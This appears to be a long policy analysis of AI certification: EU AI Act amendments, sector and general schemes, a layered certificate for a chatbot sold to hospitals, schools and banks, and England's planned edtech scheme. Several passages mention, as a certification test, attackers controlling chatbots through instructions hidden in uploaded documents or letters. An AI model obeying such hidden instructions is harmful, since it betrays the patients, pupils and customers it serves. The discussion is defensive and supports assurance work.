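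A system put on sale before the rules apply to it can generally stay on sale without new certification, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. This means companies don't have to stop sales suddenly. It also gives suppliers a reason to launch early and delay major improvements, since these would make the system subject to all the duties.

The amendments move the Act somewhat towards sector rules. Machinery now comes under its own law, which must be given equivalent AI requirements. For other regulated products, the European Commission can switch off specific AI Act duties where a product law already protects people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to say where it will do so. If a system is both a regulated product and a listed use, the supplier follows the product law's procedure.

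Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product, without an outside assessor, if it follows official standards. The amended Act confirms that adding high-risk AI doesn't remove this option. Self-assessed and externally assessed systems both carry the CE mark, but only the externally assessed ones have a four-digit number beside it that identifies the notified body. Few head teachers are likely to know that a mark without this number means the manufacturer did the assessment.

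The standards are still incomplete. In July 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published the first standard written to support the Act. It covers how suppliers of high-risk systems organise and document their quality controls. Companies that follow it will be legally presumed to meet the matching requirements, but only after the Commission formally recognises it. Bologa warns that the standard overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001 but can't replace it, so many companies will probably adopt both. Many of the other standards and guidelines were still in development when the amendments took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

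The supply of assessors is another bottleneck. TÜV-Verband, the TÜV organisations' trade association, argues that companies can sell products legally on time only if accreditation is available early enough. To speed up the process, an assessor can now apply once to work under both the AI Act and a product law. Some notified bodies for other products are also allowed to assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026, before they have a designation under the Act. But that permission ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for those products begin.

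The Act's way of describing assessors is worth copying. Each notified body gets codes for the kinds of product or biometric system it may assess, and these can be combined with codes for the AI technology. A body that knows medical devices but not language models would therefore not be fully qualified to assess a medical chatbot.

### One chatbot, three buyers

Suppose a small company buys access to a large language model, adds its own instructions and documents, and sells the result as a chatbot to hospitals, schools and banks.

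| | Hospital | School | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Tells patients how urgently they need care | Helps pupils with homework | Answers questions about loans |
| A costly mistake | Telling someone with a heart attack to wait | Doing the homework for the pupil | Quoting the wrong interest rate |
| Likely position under the AI Act | High-risk medical device, assessed by a notified body | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |
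| A change that would alter this | Only booking appointments: no longer a medical device | Marking exams: high-risk, self-assessed | Scoring applicants: high-risk, self-assessed |

The same software can therefore face an outside assessment in a hospital and none in a school. A homework tool may still do harm. England's education department was worried enough about pupils relying on AI instead of thinking for themselves that it wrote standards on the problem.

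### What sector schemes do better

Sector schemes can test for the mistakes that matter most in their sector. Suppose a general test has 2,000 questions, of which 20 describe medical emergencies. A chatbot that misses half the emergencies and gets everything else right would score 99.5%. A bank might reasonably be pleased with that score, but a hospital should refuse to use the chatbot.

The sample is also too small for a hospital. If the chatbot recognised all 20 emergencies, an assessor could be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 14% of emergencies. To bring that limit down to 1%, the chatbot would have to recognise about 300 emergencies without a miss. The same arithmetic applies to crashes of self-driving cars. Doctors would have to write or check the test cases, and a general certifier may not employ any doctors.

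Usable thresholds also differ by sector. A chatbot that sends every patient to hospital will never miss an emergency but will cause many unnecessary visits. Doctors and health authorities have experience weighing that trade-off. In a school, the threshold is how many hints a pupil should get before seeing the answer, whereas a bank customer who asks about a fee should get the answer immediately. A general criterion such as "responses are appropriate to the user" would leave each assessor to set these thresholds.

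A sector scheme can also use regulators who already have powers over the buyer. A bank supervisor can look at customers' complaints and order a bank to stop using a product, while a general certifier can only withdraw its certificate.

techUK's *A Maturing AI Assurance Ecosystem* (2025), which drew on a series of events about justice, finance, education, health and defence, found that each sector's risks, rules and working conditions affect which ethical principles come first. It also noted that people who depend on public services often can't go to another provider. A parent who dislikes a school's chatbot can't easily change schools, so a bad product may survive there longer than it would in a shop.

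Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (also abbreviated BSI) has also moved towards sector-specific criteria. It first published general criteria for AI cloud services and planned others for particular uses. It now has criteria for finance and public administration, and audits in finance have begun, according to usd AG's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues*. usd AG sells such audits, so its enthusiasm for the criteria is weak evidence that they work.

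### What a general certificate does better

Many faults have nothing to do with the sector. A chatbot that shows one user's conversation to another, or that an attacker can control by hiding instructions in an uploaded document, has a serious fault whether it is used in a hospital, a school or a bank. With three unconnected schemes, three assessors would check the same chatbot for the same faults, and the school might never hear about one that the hospital's assessor found.

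Repeating the work is expensive. Suppose an audit of the company costs £20,000, tests of the underlying model cost £30,000 and tests for each use cost £15,000 (all invented figures). The chatbot company would pay £195,000 for three complete sector schemes, or £95,000 if the schemes shared the audit and the model tests. If 100 companies used the same model and split the cost of testing it, each would pay £300 for that part and about £65,000 in total. A company that sold only to schools would save nothing on the audit, but it would still save by splitting the cost of the model tests.

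Bologa expects large companies to absorb the cost of overlapping standards and small ones to struggle. techUK recommends building on established methods before creating new ones. Its members are technology companies, which have an interest in fewer audits, but small suppliers' customers would also be worse off if those suppliers gave up.

Not every sector has the money to run a good scheme. techUK found that health and defence had more resources for AI pilots than education and justice. If every sector had to build its scheme from scratch, schools might end up with the weakest certificate or none.

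A general certificate is also available for uses that nobody has written rules for. If the company starts selling its chatbot to housing associations next year, it can show them an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate immediately. A housing scheme could take years to set up, and it would not protect tenants who got bad advice about an eviction before then.

So far the general schemes have multiplied too, although fewer conflicting marks should be another of their advantages. TÜV SÜD has its own mark for low-risk AI, such as systems that control sliding doors to save energy, according to Valve World Expo's *New TÜV SÜD Certification Mark for Low Risk AI*. TÜV Saarland's *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025) sets out another mark, based on ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments* describes a voluntary standard and quality label for low-risk AI in any industry,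 which the TÜV organisations' own AI laboratory helped to develop. With the three joint TÜV certificates and TRUSTED AI, a German-speaking buyer could soon come across seven general marks besides ISO/IEC 42001.

The public seems to want independent checks. In a survey of 1,009 people for the TÜV association, whose members sell safety certificates, 73% considered voluntary certificates and seals from independent bodies important, and only 6% trusted manufacturers the most to check safety. The figures don't show whether people could distinguish between seven different certificates.

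### A layered design

The two approaches are strong in different places, so a scheme can combine them. For the chatbot company, it would work as follows.

**The organisation.** A certifier audits the company once, under ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar standard. All three buyers need to know who handles complaints, who approves updates and how the company finds out about changes to the model. The certificate is useful to them only if it covers the team that makes the chatbot.

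The language model's developer supplies test results for a named version, covering problems such as data leaks, hidden instructions and harmful requests. The chatbot's assessor accepts a result only if the version and settings match and the test is recent. The assessor repeats any test that the chatbot company's own changes could affect. For example, a model that resists hidden instructions in a laboratory may fail to resist them once it can read hospital letters.

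Each sector writes a module listing its own harms, test cases and pass marks. The assessor applies it to the finished chatbot rather than the underlying model, because the chatbot is what patients and pupils use. The hospital module could require testing on the 300 emergencies, and the school module could use England's standards.

An entry in the public register might then look like this:

| Part | Status |
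|---|---|
| Organisation | Certified until March 2029, including the chatbot team |
| Model | Version 4.1, independently tested in October 2027 |
| Hospitals | Passed for advice on urgency, adults only, in English |
| Schools | Passed for homework help, ages 11 to 16 |
| Banks | Not assessed |

A bank could see that the company had a certificate but that nobody had tested the chatbot for the bank's purposes. For a new use such as housing advice, the parts of the certificate covering the organisation and the model would still provide some evidence, as long as the register showed "use not assessed" just as clearly. The hospital's own procedures would also need checking, and a certificate like the Joint Commission's could provide that evidence.

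The part of certification that covers the model is the least developed. If the only evidence about a model comes from its developer, that is first-party assessment, and hundreds of certificates could repeat the same mistake. TÜV-Verband's *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten* calls for independent tests of the most capable models and a binding international safety framework. TÜV-Verband's members would probably get some of the testing work, but the argument is sound, because one careful test of a widely used model could improve the evidence for every product built on it.

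Parts of this design already exist. The AI Act lets a supplier add its AI procedures to the quality system that a product law already requires. Under the amended Act, the Commission must also request standards that combine the Act's requirements with those of product laws. But nobody seems to have compared layered certificates with single ones to see which are more often accurate.

A layered certificate can also give false confidence, because it is sound only if every part is. Suppose the model evidence has a 2% chance of being wrong, the organisation's certificate 5% and the sector module 10%. If the errors are independent, all three parts are right about 84% of the time, so roughly one certificate in six has a fault. A buyer who sees three approvals may wrongly assume that each one makes the others safer.

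### Where responsibility can fall between the layers

The most likely gap is a test that each party assumes another has done. For example, the model's developer might check for hidden instructions in web pages, and the chatbot company might assume that this check also covers patients' letters. The hospital module might have no such test because security is left to the model layer. Each report would be accurate, but nobody would have tested the letters. The scheme owner can reduce this risk by requiring the assessor of the finished product to treat anything as untested unless a named report covers it under the same conditions.

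Updates create a similar problem. If the developer replaces version 4.1, the chatbot's hospital pass is based on a model it no longer uses. The AI Act's rules on modified systems may require a new assessment. As soon as the developer announces the change, the register should mark every module that relied on the old version as "retest needed".

A company can also keep its product out of a demanding module by describing its purpose narrowly. Under the amended Act, whether an AI component has a safety function depends on the purpose its supplier states, and helping users or making a service more efficient doesn't count. The component can still qualify if its failure would endanger people. Patients will ask a chatbot about chest pain even if it is sold for "general patient information", so a hospital module should test the questions they are likely to ask, including those the company tells them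 not to.

Supervisors may have the same trouble as assessors. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and, with some exceptions, products built on them by the same corporate group. Because the small company buys its model from someone else, a national authority would supervise its chatbot. Germany plans to concentrate most of this work in one agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, according to TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG*, but other supervisors may remain responsible for medical devices and banks. If a school reported that the chatbot had started encouraging a pupil to self-harm, and the cause lay in the model, the report would have to reach the chatbot company, the national authority, the AI Office and the developer, and then every hospital and bank that uses the same version.

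A sector scheme could shorten that route by making certificate holders send serious reports to the model's developer and a shared register at the same time. One party also has to be able to act before the others agree on the cause. The chatbot company can switch off its own product within minutes, so the certificate should require it to do so when a serious fault appears, whichever layer is responsible.

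## Who should run a scheme, who should pay, and should it be compulsory?

A public body is probably the best owner for a scheme that protects children. Suppliers can reasonably pay for it, as long as they can't choose their assessor. Compulsory certification would bring in the companies that most need checking, but it could do damage if introduced before there are enough assessors. England now has to settle these questions for the technology its schools use.

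### England's plan for technology in schools

On 10 November 2026 the Department for Education opened a consultation on certifying AI and other technology products for schools. *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'* (Kenney, 2026) traces the idea to a government-funded pilot, which found that schools had a "persistent challenge" in understanding which products would meet their needs. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) adds that the Information Commissioner's Office had found recurring gaps in compliance.

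The scheme would cover products such as AI tutoring tools, platforms for pupils with special educational needs, filters that block harmful websites, and the management information systems that hold pupils' records. These products would need different tests, even if they carried the same mark, because they can go wrong in very different ways. For example, an AI tutor might encourage a lonely pupil to depend on it, while a records system might leak medical details.

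The department would run the scheme, accredited assessors would check the products, and suppliers would pay fees. Certification would be voluntary at first, but ministers could make it a legal requirement if uptake is low. That threat would be more persuasive if ministers set a figure and a date, for example by committing to legislate if fewer than 70% of the AI tutors in schools are certified by 2030.

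The department expects to need at least 18 months to build the scheme, so the first certificates are unlikely to appear before May 2028. In January 2026 the government said it wanted AI tutoring tools to be available to schools by the end of 2027. Pupils could therefore use them for months before anyone could certify them. The department could shorten the gap by publishing its test conversations early and asking suppliers to report their results.

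Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) reports that companies would have to design products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children". Lucas likewise reports that the scheme will focus on safety requirements. That focus leaves out much of what the pilot found schools were struggling with. An AI tutor that is safe but teaches pupils nothing could presumably pass, so the register should state clearly that the certificate does not cover learning.

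### What suppliers, schools and critics say

Some suppliers already advertise that they meet the department's existing safety standards. Teachmate (2026), which makes AI tools for teachers, published a table of the standards explaining how it meets each one. Its chief executive and chief technology officer had worked with the department to refine the standards. Teachmate decided for itself that the filtering standard didn't apply because only teachers use its product, although it says it filters content anyway. Teachmate may well be right, but an outside assessor would have to agree before issuing a certificate.

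In Tes' *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister* (2026), the education minister Paul Waugh says schools want more certainty than a supplier's own table can give. Without certification, each school has to check the same product itself. Teachmate says 2,300 schools use its platform. If each spent five hours checking it, they would spend 11,500 hours in total, and none would have time to do it properly. One assessor could spend 200 hours on a thorough check and give all of them the result.

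The EDDS Institute, which audits education technology, gave Parliament's Education Committee the strongest evidence that paperwork isn't enough. Between September and December 2025 it audited ten platforms widely used in the UK, comparing suppliers' documents with how the systems behaved. Suppliers usually had policies but often couldn't show that they followed them. In several cases they had not completed a data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks of handling personal data, or had little evidence of security testing. Some products lacked working safeguards despite impressive compliance documents, and some technically sound ones had poor governance.

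The institute concluded that existing certificates and purchasing frameworks rely heavily on vendors' documents, and that independent checks of how systems behave are limited. Its submission doesn't name the ten platforms or say how many failed each check, so outsiders can't judge how typical the results are. The institute also runs the kind of audit it recommends. But its findings fit what happened at Energy Star, which approved products that existed only on paper.

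Some criticism is about enforcement. Before the consultation, ministers rejected amendments to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill that would have set standards for classroom technology. They offered only to "consider consulting" on certifying generative AI tools, as 5Rights Foundation complained in *UK government declines to introduce edtech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*. The November plan goes further, covering more than generative AI and mentioning legislation, but suppliers still wouldn't have to take part at first.

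Schools also can't rely on a certificate alone. In *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone*, Powell repeats a warning that the UK Safer Internet Centre's existing accreditation for school filters "is not a guarantee". The accreditation covers filtering but not monitoring (spotting signs that a pupil is at risk), so schools still have to test what they buy. Schools in England have had a legal duty to filter and monitor since 2016, and Powell argues that they need more help to meet it.

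### Who should own the scheme?

A government department has some public authority to settle contested questions, such as how much emotional attachment to an AI tutor is too much. It also doesn't need to attract customers to survive, whereas a private owner that depends on certification fees loses money whenever strict criteria put applicants off.

But the Department for Education has a conflict of interest. It wants schools to use AI, and it funds Oak National Academy, a public body that offers teachers a free AI lesson planner called Aila. If the scheme covers lesson planners, the department would be setting the rules for both Aila and its commercial rivals. It could reduce the conflict by publishing assessors' reports on publicly funded products in full and letting an outside panel hear appeals.

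A non-profit could also own a scheme. In April 2025, the non-profit Digital Promise launched *Responsibly Designed AI*, an American certificate for school products. According to its *A new certification to empower informed AI product procurement* (2025), 39 school district leaders, technology specialists, school staff and AI researchers helped to design the certificate. That gives buyers a say in the criteria, which few schemes for other industries do. But a non-profit can't require suppliers to apply, nor can it order the removal of a dangerous product from schools.

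The best arrangement for England is probably for the department to own the criteria and register while independent assessors do the testing. The department could then dismiss a careless assessor without closing the scheme.

### What makes a company take part

Suppose a company earns £200,000 a year from an essay-marking program that costs almost nothing to supply to one more school. Getting and keeping a certificate costs £20,000 a year, so the company will apply if it would otherwise lose more than a tenth of its sales. It will apply if a purchasing group with 15% of its customers insists on a certificate, but not if only 3% of its customers do.

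Suppose a rival with the same sales has a poor program that would cost another £80,000 a year to bring up to standard. The rival will apply only if it would otherwise lose more than half of its sales, so it ignores the purchasing group and keeps selling to everyone else. Modest pressure brings in companies that are nearly good enough, but reaching the others takes something close to a legal requirement.

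Governments and buyers have several ways to apply this pressure.

| Lever | How it could work for school technology | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Suppliers can't sell uncertified products to schools | Harsh if too few assessors are available |
| Public procurement | Joint purchasing deals admit only certified products | Schools that buy alone can ignore it |
| Sector regulators | Safeguarding rules tell schools to choose certified products | The duty falls on the school, not the supplier |
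| Insurance | Schools need certified products to get full cover | Insurers care only about harms that lead to claims |
| Protection from liability | A certified supplier is harder to sue | Injured people may get no compensation |

In England, the Department for Education already uses procurement to set terms for companies that sell management information systems to schools. Its new framework is a list of suppliers that have accepted those terms. Dyson (2026), in *DfE official hopes to improve ‘nightmare’ MIS procurement*, reported a department official as saying that companies that don't get onto the list will not have "agreed to treat schools fairly". The department could require certification for the next list without waiting for Parliament.

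The government could also use insurance to encourage certification. Many state schools belong to the Risk Protection Arrangement, a government alternative to commercial insurance, which has made cover for cyber incidents conditional on steps such as keeping offline backups and training staff. Using certified software could become another condition. The British government says that organisations with Cyber Essentials, its basic security certificate, make 92% fewer insurance claims. Careful organisations are more likely to get the certificate, so it probably accounts for only part of that difference, but insurers can still use it to tell which customers are cheaper to cover.

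### Does compulsion work better?

Making a scheme compulsory raises participation. Cyber Essentials began in 2014, and suppliers have needed it for some central government contracts since October of that year. It is optional for nearly everyone else, and only about 3% of businesses in the government's 2024 survey said they followed it. Malta's voluntary AI certification programme had no applicants in its first months.

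Local inspectors score the food hygiene of restaurants and shops from 0 to 5 in both England and Wales, but only Welsh businesses have to display their ratings. In recent surveys for the Food Standards Agency, about nine in ten businesses in Wales displayed them, compared with roughly two-thirds in England. English businesses with poor ratings are the least likely to display them, although their customers most need the information.

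It is less certain whether compulsory certification makes products safer. The misleading audits in Gujarat were compulsory, and so was the certificate for the fraudulent French breast implants. Compulsion makes a certificate more valuable to a bad company, which then has more reason to look for a lenient assessor or mislead a strict one. A government should therefore fix how assessors are chosen and paid before making certification compulsory.

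A voluntary scheme also gives buyers a clue that a compulsory one doesn't, because they can ask why a supplier hasn't applied. England could keep that benefit and borrow from Wales by making every supplier state its status in its sales material, even if that status is "not assessed". This rule would cost suppliers almost nothing and need no assessors.

Disclosure is probably not enough in the long run for products that talk directly to children. A pupil doesn't choose the school's AI tutor and can't avoid it by reading the label. The department could make certification compulsory for those products first and leave it voluntary for timetabling software, where a mistake is annoying but easy to fix.

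### Private certifiers with a government licence

Some researchers and legislators want a mixture of public and private control. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call their version "regulatory markets". It has four main parts:

1. The government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods can achieve those results.
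3. AI companies must buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The government checks the private regulators' performance and withdraws the licence of any that fall short.

Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI. A private regulator can pay technical staff more and change its tests within weeks. It also has a commercial reason to look for less burdensome ways to reach the same result, since AI companies will prefer a regulator that wastes less of their time.

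SB 813, a 2025 California bill, proposed a similar but voluntary scheme. The state would have approved private bodies to certify AI developers' safety practices, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. The bill did not become law that year. Later bills in American states call such bodies "independent verification organisations". No AI certifier has worked under such a licence long enough to have a record, so both sides argue mostly from theory and from other industries.

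**The case for protection from liability** is that it gives companies a reason to apply for certification without forcing them to. A developer that tests its product carefully may still lose a lawsuit, because courts haven't settled what reasonable care means for AI. With certification, developers would know in advance what is expected of them. This could especially help small companies, since one large claim could bankrupt them.

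The US state of Ohio set a precedent in data security. Since 2018, companies there that follow a recognised security standard have been able to use this as a defence when sued over a data breach. The law doesn't require a certificate, and a company has to prove in court that it followed the standard, so a false claim of compliance is less useful than it would be if a certificate alone decided the case.

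The objection to competing certifiers is that they would attract developers by being lenient. Suppose a developer expects to pay £500,000 a year in claims, and any certificate would halve this. If a strict certifier demands £200,000 of safety work and a lenient one £20,000, the developer gets the same legal protection for £180,000 less by choosing the lenient one. People injured by the product would then find it harder to get compensation, even though the product was no safer.

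Credit rating agencies show the risk of letting companies choose and pay their own certifier, as bond issuers did. US regulators had officially recognized some of these agencies. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The collapse in house prices caused some of the downgrades, but the commission also blamed pressure from the customers who paid for the ratings.

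A closer example is an American law on children's online privacy, which lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) approve private programmes that supervise websites and apps. Companies that follow an approved programme's guidelines count as complying with the FTC's rule. In 2021 the FTC removed Aristotle International from its list of approved programmes after warning that it might not be monitoring its members properly. This shows that a government can remove a weak certifier, but it was the first removal in about twenty years. The list had also included TRUSTe, which skipped many of the annual rechecks it had promised.

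Hadfield and Clark recognise the danger and rely on the government to measure results. That could work for AI essay markers, because an examination board can count wrong marks within weeks. Measuring the risk of rare disasters is much harder. Suppose the government tolerates one serious accident per 10,000 company-years (a company-year is one company operating for one year), and a lenient certifier's clients have ten times that rate. If the certifier has 50 clients, there is a 78% chance that none of them will have a serious accident in five years, in which case the government would see a perfect record and renew the certifier's licence.

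For rare dangers, a licensing authority therefore has to repeat some of the certifiers' tests itself, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. A certificate should protect a developer from liability only for the risks it covers, and the developer should lose that protection if it hid information or changed the product without a new test. A court could still presume that a certified developer was careful, as long as the injured person could present evidence that it wasn't.

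### The UK plan to train assessors first

The British government decided in 2025 to build up the people who assess AI before it tried to certify anything. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, considered three ways to improve the quality of assessments:

- Professional certification or registration would cover individual assessors.
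- Process certification would cover the methods they use. The government rejected this for the short term as too complex, lengthy and expensive, according to Tech Monitor.
- Accreditation by UKAS would cover the firms. ICAEW explains that the main obstacle was the limited number and scope of technical standards to judge the firms against.

The remaining option was to certify individuals. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025), turning an occupation into a profession usually involves training or certification, and can include codes of conduct, membership bodies and standard practices. Doctors and accountants have all of these, and their professional bodies can also expel them. AI assessors in the UK have no such body yet.

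The work began in earnest in June 2026, when the government launched an AI Assurance Consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing. Its tasks include a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills assessors need, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. The consortium has a year for its first tasks, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). techUK leads the group that advises the consortium on behalf of industry.

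The code and the skills framework were under way but unfinished by the roadmap's first anniversary in September, according to techUK's *One year on*. The government had also promised an £11 million innovation fund for better assessment methods. The National Physical Laboratory now leads a new Centre for AI Measurement to pursue the fund's aims.

Starting with people makes sense, because every scheme needs competent assessors and any sector can employ them. But training doesn't remove a conflict of interest, as Gujarat's auditors showed, and a voluntary code of ethics probably won't either unless somebody can punish those who break it.

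The roadmap is also hard to reconcile with the plan for schools. The Department for Education wants accredited assessors, but only a year earlier the science department concluded that accrediting AI assurance firms wasn't yet practical. UKAS has developed accreditation for certifiers of AI management systems, but this helps only a little, because the school scheme needs people who can test how an AI tutor responds to a distressed child.

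### Are there enough assessors?

The UK had more than 524 companies in AI assurance in 2024, and DSIT valued their contribution to the economy at £1.01 billion. These figures overstate how many assessors a certification scheme could use, because they include companies that check their own AI or sell testing software. DSIT says third-party firms are a relatively small part of the market.

DSIT thinks the market could be worth £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the use of AI fall. That would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years, and experienced assessors can't be trained that quickly without some loss of quality. Assessors need to understand machine learning and auditing, and those who work on AI for schools also need some knowledge of children.

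A rough calculation shows how a shortage of assessors would delay the English scheme. Suppose 600 products each need 12 days of an assessor's time, and an assessor can spend 180 days a year on assessments. The scheme would need 40 assessors to check everything in a year. With 10, the last product would wait four years, by which time the first certificates would probably have expired.

If the law required a certificate from the first day, schools would have to give up good products that were still awaiting assessment, or the department would have to press assessors to hurry. A voluntary start avoids this, because suppliers will apply gradually. The department could publish the average waiting time and make certification compulsory for a type of product only once the wait had fallen below, say, three months.

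The scheme could also recruit more widely by admitting start-ups in stages. A new firm could start with automated tests of accuracy and security, which are easy to repeat, then move on to interviews and judgements about child development once its first results have been checked.

### Getting access to the evidence

Even a well-trained assessor can't do much without information from the supplier. Suppliers worry about trade secrets, personal data and security, and the law firm Burges Salmon notes that without clear guidance they may withhold information when in doubt. The consortium is therefore mapping what developers need to show assessors.

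How much access an assessor needs depends on the question. An assessor can find out whether an AI essay marker is biased just by running it on new essays, but needs the company's test records to find out whether the company tested it properly. Checking whether the test essays were in the training data requires that data or a way to search it. A scheme could specify the access needed for each criterion, so that a company knows what it must reveal before it pays the fee.

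Two problems would remain. First, many education companies build on a language model from a much larger developer, so they can't show an assessor records they have never seen. A group of suppliers, or the department on their behalf, would have more power to demand those records from the developer. Second, the records may not exist. Some companies in the EDDS Institute's audits had no complete impact assessment. In such cases the scheme should treat missing evidence as a failure, since a company could otherwise get a better result by not keeping records.

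### What certification costs a small supplier

The assessor's fee is often the smaller part of the cost of certification. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that verification would cost the supplier of a high-risk system between €3,000 and €7,500. A study for the Commission put the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000. A large company usually has such a system already, but a small start-up may not.

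A flat fee is also much harder on small companies. Suppose an assessment costs £15,000 and schools pay £1,000 a year for a product. The fee is 37.5% of a year's sales for a company with 40 schools, but only 0.75% for one with 2,000. The small company might well give up, even if its product is better.

The cost is modest when everyone shares it. If 90 small companies and 10 large ones of these sizes each need an assessment, the total is £1.5 million, or about £64 for each school that uses a product. But if a levy on sales covered the whole amount, each small company would pay about £2,500. Each large company would pay about £127,000, more than eight times the cost of its own assessment, and would object with some justification.

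The department could compromise by charging large companies the full cost of their assessments and subsidising small ones. In this example, if small companies paid £2,500 each, the subsidy would be about £1.1 million a year. Schools save time when they no longer have to check products themselves, so there is a fair case for public money. However the cost is split, the department should collect the fees in a common fund and choose the assessors itself.
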